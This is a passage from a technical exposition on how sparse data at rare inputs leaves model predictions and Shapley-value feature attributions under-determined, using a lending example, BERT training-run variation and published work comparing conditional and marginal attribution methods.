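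Outside the support, the prediction can change without affecting the loss. If no income within one standard deviation of the applicant's can occur, adding a triangular bump that fits in the gap raises only the penalty. Changing the prediction by one month then raises the penalized loss by at most 2.67λ, or 0.00027. Reducing λ by a factor of 100 reduces this bound by the same factor, but reduces the increases in the table by only a factor of ten. A weaker penalty therefore makes predictions easier to change everywhere, and most of all where there are no data.

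The exponents of λ and of the density both depend on the number of features. For s = 2, the increase in penalized loss from shifting the prediction by a fixed amount at a well-populated point scales as λ^(1/4) with one feature, λ^(1/2) with two and λ^(3/4) with three. At λ = 0.0001 these factors are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, compared with 0.0001 outside the support. The exponent of the density falls from 3/4 to 1/2 to 1/4. With more features and the same degree of smoothness, the penalty therefore does more to fix the prediction, and being in a dense region matters less. The result also requires s > d/2, so with 20 features it covers only functions with more than ten derivatives.

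These formulas use the true density. Pauwels and colleagues point out that in a finite sample, as λ goes to zero, the regularized Christoffel function falls to 1/n at each distinct training input and to order λ everywhere else. Every gap between neighbouring training inputs then behaves like a region outside the support. They also conjecture that their result inside the support fails for the Gaussian kernel, which is a very common choice. In their simulations with that kernel, sudden changes in the density affected the function well beyond their immediate neighbourhood.

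### Single examples and facts that occur once

The leave-one-out formula for least squares also holds with a penalty. If f₋ᵢ(xᵢ) is the prediction for row i after refitting without that row, then

f(xᵢ) = f₋ᵢ(xᵢ) + ℓᵢ · (yᵢ − f₋ᵢ(xᵢ)), with ℓᵢ = 1/(n C_λ(xᵢ)).

Including a row in the training data thus moves the prediction for that row a fraction ℓᵢ, the leverage, of the way from the value the other rows support to the row's own label. A model has memorised a row if ℓᵢ is close to one. In the income example, the leverage is 0.8 per cent at the mean and 7.5 per cent at three standard deviations from it.

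A loan can be so far from all others that they have no influence on the model's prediction for it. If such a loan has a delay of two months and the penalty is on slope and size, the share is one third at λ = 0.0001, and the model predicts 0.67 months. At λ = 0.000001, the share is 98 per cent and the model predicts 1.96 months. How closely the model reproduces the same label therefore depends on the strength of the penalty.

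Memorisation matters most for facts that follow no pattern, such as a person's date of birth. Neighbouring rows don't help predict these facts, so a model can know only the ones it has seen. The Good–Turing estimate uses the share of training rows whose input occurs exactly once to estimate the share of new cases whose input is not in the training data. An input with probability p is missing from n rows with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the expected share of new cases with an unseen input is Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ, summed over inputs. The probability that an input occurs exactly once in n + 1 rows is (n + 1)p(1 − p)ⁿ. Summing this over inputs and dividing by n + 1 gives the expected share of rows whose input occurs once, which is also Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ.

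If the lender also recorded each borrower's employer, and 600 of the 10,000 loans had an employer that appeared only once, about 6 per cent of new applicants would come from employers absent from the records. If delays varied between employers without any pattern, the model's predictions for that 6 per cent could reflect the employer only by chance. The training loss would not reveal this, because a flexible model could fit all 600 loans exactly.

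### Intervals that assume nothing about the conditional mean

The range depends on someone's choice of λ, s and the norm, and a wrong choice makes it wrong. Statisticians have therefore asked how precisely the data can fix a conditional mean without such choices. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studies intervals for the probability of a yes that must be valid for every distribution of the data. Each interval only has to contain the true probability in 95 per cent of cases on average over new inputs, not at each input separately.

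She proves that, for continuous features, such intervals cannot shrink to zero length as n grows, except where outcomes are almost certain. However many loans the data contain, the average length of a valid 95 per cent interval would be at least 0.95 out of a possible 1 if every borrower had a default probability of 0.5, and at least 0.75 if that probability were 0.1.

The reason is that any such interval must also contain the outcome itself 95 per cent of the time. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give a short proof:

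1. Draw a very long list of M cases from the true distribution. With continuous features, no two have the same input.
2. Treat the list as a distribution in its own right. Each input on it has one outcome, so the conditional mean at that input equals the outcome.
3. The interval must be valid for this distribution too, so it must contain the outcome with the required probability.
4. Drawing n + 1 cases from the list gives the same results as drawing them from the true distribution, unless some case comes up twice. The probability of that is at most n(n + 1)/2M, which a large enough M makes negligible.

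With 10,000 loans and a list of a trillion cases, the probability in the last step is about 0.00005. The lender cannot tell a smooth conditional mean with noisy outcomes from a jagged one with no noise, so the interval has to allow for both.

Repeated inputs are what separates the two possibilities, because two different outcomes at the same input must involve noise. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, work out how many repeats are enough. They define the effective support size M as the smallest number of distinct inputs that together account for most of the probability. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the average length of a valid interval is at least a constant times

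min { M^(1/4) / n^(1/2), 1 },

where the constant depends on the noise and the confidence level. The interval can shrink towards zero only if M is small compared with n².

The square comes from counting pairs. Among n rows drawn from M equally likely inputs, the expected number of pairs with the same input is n(n − 1)/(2M). With 20 yes/no features, M is about a million, and 10,000 loans contain about 48 such pairs. With 27 features, M exceeds n² and the expected number of pairs falls below one. Real data usually concentrate on far fewer combinations than are possible, so the effective M can be much smaller.

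To prove the lower bound, Lee and Barber split the outcomes at each input into a lower and an upper half. They then flip a coin for each input to decide which half to make slightly more likely, by an amount ε. This shifts the conditional mean up at some inputs and down at others. If each input appears at most once in the data, then averaged over the coin flips, the data have the same distribution as before. In general, the chance of detecting the shifts is at most of order ε²n/√M. Shifts of size M^(1/4)/n^(1/2) can therefore go unnoticed, and a valid interval must be wide enough to include them. Knowing the exact distribution of the inputs doesn't help, since the shifts affect only the outcomes.

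Lee and Barber also construct an interval that attains this rate in favourable cases, even when M is larger than n and most new inputs have never occurred. The interval is of limited help in explaining the prediction at one rare input, because their method uses the repeated inputs to estimate a model's average error and then puts the same margin around every prediction. A lender could have a valid interval for applicants in general, however wrong the prediction for student homeowners was. The method also needs bounded outcomes, so the lender would first have to cap the recorded delay. Lee and Barber prove that, without a bound, a valid 95 per cent interval would have to contain any given number at least 95 per cent of the time.

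### What inference at a single point assumes

Methods that give an interval for one chosen input must add assumptions. The classical assumption is that the function has a known degree of smoothness β. The best intervals then have a length of order n^(−β/(2β+d)), as Barber summarises. For n = 10,000 rows and β = 1, this is 0.05 with d = 1 feature and 0.46 with d = 10. If β is unknown, no method can be valid for rough functions and also give the shorter interval whenever the function is smooth, at least for a fixed point. Restrictions on shape can partly replace knowledge of β. *Doubly robust pointwise confidence intervals for a monotonic continuous treatment effect curve* (2025) assumes that the curve only rises or only falls, which makes some adaptation to unknown smoothness possible.

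*Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference* (Sui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) keeps the smoothness assumption and adds one about the density. It constructs intervals for E[Y | X = x₀] from a few labelled rows, many unlabelled rows and an existing model's predictions. The method assumes that x₀ lies in the interior of the input region, that the density there stays between two positive constants, and that the conditional mean belongs to a smooth kernel class. The existing model can shorten the interval, but the method does not rely on its accuracy, because labelled rows near x₀ correct its errors.

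*Effect-Wise Inference for Smoothing Spline ANOVA on Tensor-Product Sobolev Space* (2026) splits the function into effects of single features and interactions between them, and gives pointwise intervals for each part. The penalty must shrink faster than 1/√n, but not too fast. Tensor-product smoothness is a stronger assumption than the smoothness in the Sobolev formula above, and under it an interaction between several features is only slightly harder to estimate than the effect of one.

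*Adaptive Confidence Sets for Binary Regression without Design Smoothness* (Aronow and Lopatto, 2026) shows how much depends on the lower bound for the density. Its confidence sets cover the whole function rather than one point, and they allow the density to be arbitrarily irregular, provided it stays above a known positive constant. If the density is zero on some region, the data do not identify the function there, because two functions that differ only in that region produce the same data.

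A lower bound on the density guarantees that rows accumulate near every input as n grows. The bound therefore excludes inputs outside the support and implies that more data will solve the problem of rarity. Anyone who applies one of these intervals to a rare input needs a reason to believe the bound holds there, and a histogram of the training data cannot provide one for a region that contains no rows.

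### Models with equal scores and different behaviour

The freedom these results describe also appears in practice. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) took 100 copies of BERT, an early language model already trained on general text, and trained each further on MNLI, a data set of sentence pairs. Each model had to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The training runs differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples.

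The researchers then tested all 100 models on new MNLI pairs and on HANS, a set of pairs in which a model can't rely on shared words. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". The table gives the accuracy on MNLI and on the five types of HANS pair where the second sentence reuses words from the first but does not follow from it. Guessing would score 50 per cent on HANS.

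| Test | Lowest of 100 runs (%) | Highest (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New MNLI pairs | 83.6 | 84.8 | 84 |
| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 |
| Prepositional phrase | 4 | 76 | 41 |
| Relative clause | 9 | 67 | 33 |
| Conjunction | 12 | 72 | 45 |
| Passive | 0 | 4 | 1 |

A score on ordinary test data would not distinguish a model that gets two thirds of the swapped pairs right from one that gets them all wrong. These models also seem to have reached different kinds of solution. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later researchers found the runs that did well on these pairs and the runs that relied on shared words in separate basins of the loss, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

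The effect also appeared on ordinary sentences. On the 9,815 new MNLI pairs, all 100 models were right on 6,526 and all were wrong on 526. On the remaining 2,763, or 28 per cent, whether a model was right depended on the run, although the models' overall scores differed by at most 1.2 percentage points.

Scores can be stable across training runs because such disagreements cancel. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 training runs each of BERT-base and the larger BERT-large on another sentence-pair task. For BERT-base, the error rate on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but the estimated standard deviation over the whole distribution of such pairs was only 0.21. Most of the variation on the test set came from which examples a run got wrong, and the runs were nearly equal in overall quality.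 For BERT-large the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so some runs were better than others overall. The BERT-base result is reassuring for someone choosing a model by its average error, but not for someone explaining one prediction, because disagreements between runs cannot cancel at a single input.

BERT is small by current standards, so today's language models may vary more or less than this between runs. McCoy and colleagues compared types of sentence rather than inputs with known counts, so their results do not show how disagreement depends on k. They do show that models with equal scores can behave very differently on cases that the training data represent poorly.

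### When the procedure's bias is a good guide

One could reply that there is good reason for the training procedure's preferences, because smooth functions, additive models and standard network designs have predicted well before. Choosing at random among all the predictions that fit the data would be far worse, so the procedure's prediction deserves some trust even at an input with no matches.

The data can still support the prediction indirectly if the procedure has a record on similar gaps. With 20 yes/no features, the lender has 190 pairs of features. For each of the 189 other pairs, it can hide the loans with one combination of values, refit the additive model and compare the predictions with the hidden outcomes. If the model does well almost every time, that is evidence for the procedure, and it supports the prediction of 1.5 months for student homeowners to the extent that this pair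 resembles the others. The support would be weak if student homeowners were rare for a reason that also affects repayment, such as parents who buy the home and cover missed payments. Knowledge of how the outcomes arise, such as a physical law that makes a response smooth, can also support a bias.

Agreement between repeated runs is much weaker support. In the lender's example with "no" coded as −1, every run that starts from zero predicts exactly 0.00 months for student homeowners, and every fit of the additive model predicts 1.50. The true average could be near either number or neither. Averaging more runs brings the result closer to the procedure's average prediction, which may not be close to the conditional mean.

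The 100 BERT models show the same thing with real data. On passive sentences, all of them scored between 0 and 4 per cent, so they agreed closely and were nearly always wrong. They had the same architecture, pretraining and MNLI examples, along with a tendency to treat words shared by two sentences as a sign that one implies the other.

How much the runs disagree depends partly on how widely the lender spreads the starting values. With yes coded as 1 and no as 0, the prediction for a student homeowner is 1.5 months plus the starting value of e. If the lender draws starting values with a standard deviation of 0.01, a hundred runs will agree to within a few hundredths of a month, but with a standard deviation of 1, they will spread over several months. The loans are the same in both cases and contain no information about e.

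Disagreement between runs is more informative than agreement. If runs with the same training loss give clearly different predictions at an input, the data and the training procedure together do not determine the prediction there, and an explanation of any one run partly describes its random start. If the runs agree, the next step is to vary what they have in common, such as the coding, the penalty and the model class, or to search for near-best models that give different predictions. McCoy and colleagues suggest making runs more consistent by using models with stronger built-in preferences or training sets that represent more kinds of sentence. Only the added examples would also provide evidence that the shared prediction is correct.

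## How a change at a rare input passes into the explanation

If the lender's model predicts 2.5 months for student homeowners instead of 1.5, the average-outcome sentence changes only for those borrowers. But each attribution combines predictions at many inputs, so a change at one rare input can also alter the attributions for common ones, by an amount that depends on the choice of averages.

### From the prediction to the value function

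Conditional and marginal averages share one recipe for v(S). They keep the explained input's values on the features in S, fill in the other features from some distribution, and average the model's output over the results. Suppose the prediction at a rare input x0 rises by δ and no other prediction changes. Then v(S) rises by δ times the probability that the filled-in input is exactly x0. This probability is zero if the explained input differs from x0 on any feature in S. If the two agree on all of S, the rise is

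- δ · p(x0) / P(X_S = x0_S) for a conditional average,
- δ · P(X_U = x0_U) for a marginal average,

where p(x0) is the probability of x0 and U is the set of features outside S. With continuous features, the same reasoning applies to a small region around x0 instead of a single point.

The training loss multiplies the squared change by p(x0), but a conditional average multiplies the change δ by p(x0) / P(X_S = x0_S), where the denominator is the share of cases that have the known values. That share shrinks as more features become known, and it equals p(x0) when all of them are known. The value of the full set therefore changes by δ, however rare x0 is.

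In the lending example, x0 is the student homeowner and δ is one month. This change raises the training loss by 0.001. The table gives the resulting rise in each value, in months, for two explained inputs.

| Features treated as known | Student homeowner, conditional | Student homeowner, marginal | Student without a home, conditional | Student without a home, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
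| Student status | 0.005 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.2 |
| Home ownership | 0.005 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The 0.005 is the share of student loans that went to homeowners, 10 out of 2,000. The 0.2 is the share of homeowners among all borrowers, which a marginal average uses even for students.

For the student homeowner, the attribution to being a student rises by

- ½(0.005 − 0.001) + ½(1 − 0.005) = 0.4995 under conditional averages,
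- ½(0.2 − 0.001) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.4995 under marginal averages.

Owning a home receives the same 0.4995. The two averages agree because the example has as many students as homeowners. With unequal numbers they would split the change slightly differently, but the two shares would still sum to 0.999, since the attributions must add up to f(x) − v(∅). Switching from one kind of average to the other therefore doesn't protect the explanation of the rare input itself. Under conditional averages, the attribution to home ownership for this borrower is −0.55 months in the original model. After the change it is −0.05, and if the prediction had fallen by a month instead, it would be −1.05.

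For the student without a home, whose own prediction hasn't changed, the kind of average matters a great deal:

- Under conditional averages, being a student gains ½(0.005 − 0.001) + ½(0 − 0) = 0.002, and not owning a home changes by ½(0 − 0.001) + ½(0 − 0.005) = −0.003.
- Under marginal averages, being a student gains ½(0.2 − 0.001) + ½(0 − 0) = 0.0995, and not owning a home changes by ½(0 − 0.001) + ½(0 − 0.2) = −0.1005.

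Marginal averages of the original model give this applicant 0.80 months for being a student and 0.10 for not owning a home. After the change, the figures are 0.90 and almost exactly zero. If the prediction for student homeowners had instead fallen by a month, they would be 0.70 and 0.20. So the lender could tell an ordinary applicant that not owning a home contributed nothing, or that it contributed 0.20 months, depending on what the model predicts for ten other people. The stricter tolerance based on sampling noise lets the prediction for student homeowners move by only 0.20 months. The attribution to not owning a home then stays between 0.08 and 0.12.

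Conditional averages keep the disturbance small here because students and homeowners are both common. They limit it less when the explained input shares a rare value with x0. Suppose again that three borrowers have salaries in Swiss francs, and that the lender's model uses currency, student status and home ownership. Raising the prediction for one of the three by a month adds 0.0001 to the training loss. If a second of the three differs from the first on both other features, v(currency) for the second borrower rises by a third of a month and the attribution to currency rises by 0.11 months, although the second borrower's own prediction does not change.

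### The average effect over all explained inputs

The bound by Miroshnikov and colleagues from the first section limits the average squared change in conditional attributions to the average squared change in the predictions. The formula above shows how this is consistent with a full-size change at x0. A conditional value changes by δp(x0)/P(X_S = x0_S), but only for the share P(X_S = x0_S) of cases that agree with x0 on S. Its average squared change is therefore δ²p(x0) multiplied by p(x0)/P(X_S = x0_S), which is never more than δ²p(x0), the average squared change in the predictions. In the lending example, the squared changes in the two attributions add up to 0.0005 on average over all borrowers, half of the 0.001 that the bound allows. The ten student homeowners account for 99 per cent of that 0.0005.

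Under marginal averages the same sum is 0.0085, more than eight times the average squared change in the predictions. Most of it comes from the 3,980 borrowers who are either students or homeowners but not both. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that no general bound of this kind exists for marginal attributions when the features depend on one another strongly enough. For a change confined to one combination of values, A on one feature and B on another, they calculate how far the average squared change in either attribution exceeds that in the predictions. Up to a term that stays bounded, the ratio is

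¼ · [P(A)P(B) / P(A and B)] · [P(A) + P(B)].

The first bracket is how often the combination would occur if the features were unrelated, divided by how often it does occur. For student homeowners it is 0.04/0.001 = 40, so the formula gives 4, close to the exact ratio of 4.2. If the records contained one student homeowner instead of ten, the formula would give 40.

If the data can't produce a student homeowner, the change affects no output on the data, and the ratio has no finite value. For every student without a home, the attribution to being a student would still rise by 0.10 months, and the attribution to not owning a home would fall by the same amount. Two models that return the same output for every borrower the data can produce would then have different marginal attributions for ordinary borrowers. Miroshnikov and colleagues call the marginal attribution "ill-posed" here, meaning that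 the model's behaviour on the data doesn't determine it.

Explanations can differ even when neither model has an isolated jump at one input. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) compares two logistic regressions on four features, the first two of which are always equal. One model has coefficients 5, 0, 3 and 1, and the other has 0, 5, 3 and 1. The models agree on every input that can occur, and their conditional attributions were nearly identical, but their marginal attributions could differ widely. This contrast shrank as the researchers weakened the correlation between the first two features, which turned the inputs where the models disagree into ordinary data.

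Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, measured how often such changes reorder the features. Their data had two features with a correlation of 0.85, and the outcome equaled the first. They compared the correct model with one that added five times the second feature outside a region meant to hold 99.9 per cent of the probability. They used interventional averages, which fix the known features as an experimenter would and coincide with marginal averages under simple causal assumptions. With these averages, the second feature ranked above the first in none of the 500 test cases for the correct model, but in more than half for the altered one.

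Taufiq and colleagues report that both models had a test error of zero. By the formula for the added error, however, the change should raise the expected squared error by about 0.2, a fifth of the outcome's variance, because the added term is large where it applies. A sample of 500 cases has a 61 per cent chance of containing none from a region with probability 0.001. The change would go unnoticed in this experiment because the test set is too small, and a larger one would reveal it.

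### Two results that seem to conflict

Researchers have disagreed about whether conditional averages solve this problem. In *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2021) argue that they do, because conditional attributions are the same for any two models that agree on the data distribution. Marginal attributions can differ between such models, and earlier work had shown that people can exploit this by altering a model so that its marginal attributions hide its reliance on a sensitive feature. In *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) reply that conditional averages can be manipulated too.

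Lin and colleagues turn the favourable claim into a set of bounds. Their general result concerns any part of the input space. Let Q be the probability that a filled-in input lies in that part, and let B be a limit on the size of the predictions. Then v(S) differs between two models by at most

(largest difference within the part) · Q + 2B · (1 − Q).

In the lending example, we take the part to be everyone except student homeowners, because the two models agree exactly there. For a student without a home, when only student status is known, 1 − Q is 0.005 under conditional averages and 0.2 under marginal ones. Replacing the worst-case difference 2B with the actual difference of one month gives 0.005 and 0.2 months, which match the values in the table.

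Conditional averages fill in only inputs from the support, so taking the support as the part makes Q equal to 1, and v(S) can change by at most the largest difference between the models on the support. Marginal and fixed-baseline averages can use inputs outside the support, so for them the bound is the largest difference anywhere. Each attribution is an average of differences between two values of v, so it changes by at most twice the bound on v(S). For d features, the Euclidean distance between the two models' lists of attributions is therefore at most 2√d times the largest difference. With two features and a one-month change, this bound is 2.83 months, while the actual distance for the student homeowner is 0.71 months. Lin and colleagues describe their bounds as conservative.

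Yeh and colleagues measure the difference between two models, f₁ and f₂, in another way, weighting it at each input x by p(x), so the models can differ widely where data are rare. They call a value function strongly T-robust if, whenever |f₁(x) − f₂(x)| · p(x) is at most ε for all x, every v(S) differs between the two models by at most Tε. They prove that conditional averages are not strongly T-robust for any finite T.

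Their counterexample compares two models on two independent normal features. The first is f₁(x) = x₁, and the second, f₂, adds a constant C to f₁ when x₂ equals one extreme value t. The density at the explained input (0, t) is below 1/T, so the weighted difference there is below C/T, and T-robustness would require v(x₂) to change by less than C. But v(x₂) changes by exactly C, because f₂ adds the constant in every case with x₂ = t. The same problem arises in the lending example, which doesn't condition on an event of probability zero. There the weighted difference is 0.001 and the value with both features known changes by 1, so T would have to be at least 1,000 for the bound to hold.

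The two results are compatible because they start from different premises. The one-month change is small when weighted by probability, and so is its effect on the training loss, but the largest difference on the support is a full month. The bound by Lin and colleagues allows the attributions to move on that scale, and for the student homeowner they do. A low average loss limits the largest difference only through the probability of the rarest input, p_min. If the average squared difference is at most ε, the largest difference is at most √(ε/p_min). This limit is one month for the lender and, for a fixed ε, grows without bound as p_min falls to zero.

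The definition by Yeh and colleagues is also very demanding. When all features are known, conditional and marginal averages both return f(x), so no averaging softens the change. Any value function that returns f(x) in this case must violate the definition at sufficiently rare inputs. Yeh and colleagues satisfy it with a value function that multiplies the prediction by the density, so the attributions no longer add up to a difference between predictions. Their theorem is therefore no reason to prefer marginal averages, which also violate the definition.

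Taufiq and colleagues make the opposite objection, that the definition is too narrow because it limits the difference at every input to ε/p(x). They instead consider two models that are close on a chosen set of inputs and unrestricted elsewhere. They prove that if the set has probability below 1, there is no finite T for conditional averages, marginal averages or the density-weighted version. The lender's two models agree on 99.9 per cent of cases, but a large enough change in the predictions for the remaining ten borrowers could move v(student) by any amount.

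The table compares these ways of measuring how far apart two models are. A "yes" means that a small value guarantees similar attributions, whatever the data distribution.

| Difference between the models | Value after the one-month change | Conditional attributions | Marginal attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest difference anywhere | 1 month | yes | yes |
| Largest difference on the support | 1 month | yes | no |
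| Average squared difference over the data | 0.001 | only on average over inputs | no |
| Largest difference weighted by probability | 0.001 | no | no |
| Largest difference on the other 99.9 per cent of cases | 0 | no | no |

The training loss relates most closely to the average squared difference, and for conditional averages a limit at a single explained input x follows from it too. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, and the cases that match x on S make up a share P(X_S = x_S) of the whole. If the average squared difference is at most ε, v(S) can therefore move by at most

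√(ε / P(X_S = x_S)).

This limit is the half-width √(εn/k) calculated earlier, except that k now counts the rows that match on the features in S. At ε = 0.001, no conditional value for a student without a home can move by more than 0.07 months, apart from rounding, no matter which or how many predictions change. For a student homeowner, the limit is one month, and the value with both features known reaches it. Anyone judging a conditional attribution can compute the limit for each S from the counts alone. With 20 features, many applicants who look ordinary on each feature will match few rows on all of them, so their attributions can also change substantially.

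### The Census experiments

Frye et al. and Yeh et al. both tested their claims on the Census Income data, a public data set for predicting from demographic features whether a person earns more than $50,000. Each group compared an original neural network with another that made almost the same predictions, and measured how much credit "sex" received in each.

In the test by Frye and colleagues, the two networks made identical predictions for 98.5 per cent of the data. The marginal attribution to sex, summarised over the whole data set, fell to zero for the altered network. The conditional attributions were similar for both networks.

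Yeh and colleagues started with a network trained on outcomes with an added dependence on sex, then altered it. The altered network made the same prediction as the original for over 99 per cent of test points. The two networks' probabilities differed by an average of 0.07 where their predictions disagreed and 0.01 elsewhere. The researchers estimated conditional averages by sampling from an estimated density and, separately, with a surrogate model that predicts the network's output from some of the features. The attribution to sex fell by more than half with both methods, and became negative when they used marginal averages instead.

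In the surrogate comparison, Yeh and colleagues altered the surrogate but not the network it was meant to explain. The surrogate's loss rose from 0.0136 to 0.0139 on the training data and fell from 0.0278 to 0.0277 on the validation data. Both changes were smaller than the variation between runs, which was about 0.001, yet the two surrogates produced very different attributions for sex. A surrogate's loss is an average over rows and sets of features, so it hides errors at rare inputs, just as the original model's loss does. The experiment is good evidence that a low surrogate loss doesn't guarantee an accurate attribution, but it doesn't show that the exact conditional averages changed.

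The sampling result does concern a changed network, but it depends on the estimated density. Yeh and colleagues kept the output of the classifier used for that estimate between 0.01 and 0.99 for numerical stability. This could give too much weight to inputs that rarely or never occur, and part of the fall in the attribution may come from those inputs.

If 0.01 and 0.07 are typical differences rather than averages over very uneven ones, the root mean square difference between the networks is about 0.012. By the bound of Miroshnikov and colleagues, exact conditional attributions could then differ by no more than about that amount in root mean square over the population, all features taken together. The attribution to sex could fall by half within this limit only if it was originally at most a few percentage points of probability. The published attributions can't be used to check this, because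 the researchers rescaled them so that their absolute values sum to one.

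## Choosing which inputs the explanation averages over

With either conditional or marginal averages, almost all of a change in the model's prediction at a rare input carries over to the explanation of that input, so robustness at rare inputs is no reason to prefer either. The two averages differ in which other predictions affect the explanation and in what the scores measure.

### Averages over matching cases

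The conditional average, v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], uses only inputs that the data distribution can produce. Its main attraction is that if f is the best squared-error predictor given all features, v(S) is the best such predictor given only the features in S, as Covert and colleagues showed. A conditional attribution then measures how much a well-informed forecaster would revise the forecast after learning the feature's value.

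The main objection is that features the model ignores can receive a large share. Sundararajan and Najmi show this with a model that returns y² and never reads x:

| Probability | x | y | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| (1 − ε)/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1 − ε)/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

At the rare input (5, 5), the output exceeds the average by 22.5(1 − ε). If x = 5, then y must also be 5 and the output must be 25. Whichever feature becomes known first therefore receives the whole difference, and each feature comes first in half of the orderings. As a result, x, which the model does not use, gets 11.25(1 − ε), the same as y. This amount grows as the input becomes rarer.

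The effect is smaller in the lending example. Suppose a second model predicts two months for students and one month for everyone else, ignoring home ownership. For a student homeowner, conditional averages still attribute −0.10 months to home ownership, because homeowners are rarely students. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in their diabetes model, which used only three of ten features. They warn that someone auditing a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it uses a forbidden feature.

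Some researchers want features the model doesn't use to receive some of the credit for a prediction. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2019), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, give the example of redlining, where a lender's algorithm never uses a protected attribute but treats people differently through features related to it. A method that always gives unused features zero credit cannot reveal this. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, agree that conditional attributions can help, but note that a correlation analysis can also find such proxies.

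Another reply is that the data may not show whether a feature is unused. A model that returned x² when x = 5 and y² otherwise would give the same output in all three rows of the table. The two models differ only at inputs such as (5, 1), which never occur. Taufiq and colleagues argue similarly that if two functions agree wherever their behaviour matters and one of them depends on a feature, giving that feature a score of zero would be misleading. This reply is good when only the model's behaviour on real cases matters, but weaker when a rule forbids the program from reading the feature, since an auditor can inspect the code or test the model at (5, 1).

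Conditional attributions also depend on which features the explanation includes. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from four features, using health survey data on 25,535 people. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, it received a share of the attribution and the other features' shares fell. A report of conditional attributions should therefore list every feature in the calculation, including any that the model does not use.

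### Averages over the population or one reference case

Let U be the set of features outside S. The marginal average is

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_U)],

where X_U comes from the whole population. A baseline average replaces the population with one reference case x′:

v(S) = f(x_S, x′_U).

Under either formula, making an unused feature known leaves v unchanged, so the feature receives zero.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a causal argument for marginal averages. They distinguish the true features of a person from the values that someone feeds into the program. Learning that a borrower is a student changes what one should expect about home ownership, but typing "student" into the program does not change the other entries. In Judea Pearl's notation, where do(X_S = x_S) means setting the values instead of observing them, this gives

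E[output | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_U)].

Using the formula requires no knowledge of how student status and home ownership affect each other in the world, only the assumption that the inputs cause the output. Janzing and colleagues illustrate the difference between conditional and marginal averages with two yes/no features that are always equal and a model that returns the first. When both features are 1, the second receives an attribution of 1/4 under conditional averages and zero under marginal averages.

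They also explain why this doesn't contradict Shapley's theorem, under which a feature that never changes v gets zero credit. The second feature never changes f, but it does change v when v is computed with conditional averages.

Chen and colleagues tested which attributions would help rejected loan applicants. They trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by attribution. They then reset up to ten features, one at a time, to their population means. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This is weak evidence because the test favours marginal averages by construction. In a linear model, the marginal attribution is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, and resetting the feature to its mean changes the output by exactly that amount. The experiment also didn't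 test whether an applicant could change one feature and keep the rest.

Marginal and baseline averages mix values from different people, which can create impossible inputs. *Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2022) gives examples such as people who finished high school before they were born and patients whose systolic blood pressure is below their diastolic pressure. The paper argues that users cannot trust an explanation that relies on predictions for such inputs.

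One of their examples has three yes/no features and seven equally likely combinations. The eighth, (1, 1, 0), is impossible. The model returns 1 for that combination and 0 for every possible one. Yet at (0, 0, 0), marginal averages give 1/21 to the third feature and −1/42 to each of the others. All three numbers come from the model's output at the impossible combination.

A rare value makes the problem worse. For a borrower paid in Swiss francs, the marginal average when only the currency is known combines that currency with the other features of all 10,000 borrowers. At most three of these combinations occur in the data, but the average looks well supported because it has 10,000 terms. The conditional average has at most three terms, so it is easy to see how few data support it.

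Choosing a baseline carefully can avoid many of these inputs. If the baseline for the student without a home is someone who is neither a student nor a homeowner, the calculation never uses the prediction for student homeowners, so changing that prediction has no effect. If the baseline is instead a homeowner who isn't a student, v(student) is the prediction for student homeowners. Raising that prediction by a month raises the attribution to being a student by half a month and lowers the attribution to not owning a home by the same amount. Under marginal averages, the shift was only 0.10 months. Before using a baseline, the lender should count the training rows that match each combination it creates.

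### Model behaviour in empty regions

Predictions for unusual combinations would do little harm if models extrapolated sensibly to regions without data. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, tested whether they do, using permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among the rows and measures how much the model's loss rises. Permutation importance is not a Shapley value, but shuffling creates the same kind of mixed inputs as marginal averaging.

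The researchers simulated ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1, and an outcome equal to their weighted sum plus a little noise. The first five features had a weight of 1, and the other five had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Only the first two features were correlated. They then fitted linear models, random forests and neural networks with one hidden layer of 20 units to samples of 2,000 rows.

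When the first two features were independent, all three kinds of model ranked the features correctly. When the correlation between them was 0.9, the linear models still did, but the forests and networks ranked those two above the three other features that had the same weight, and often above the feature with a weight of 1.2.

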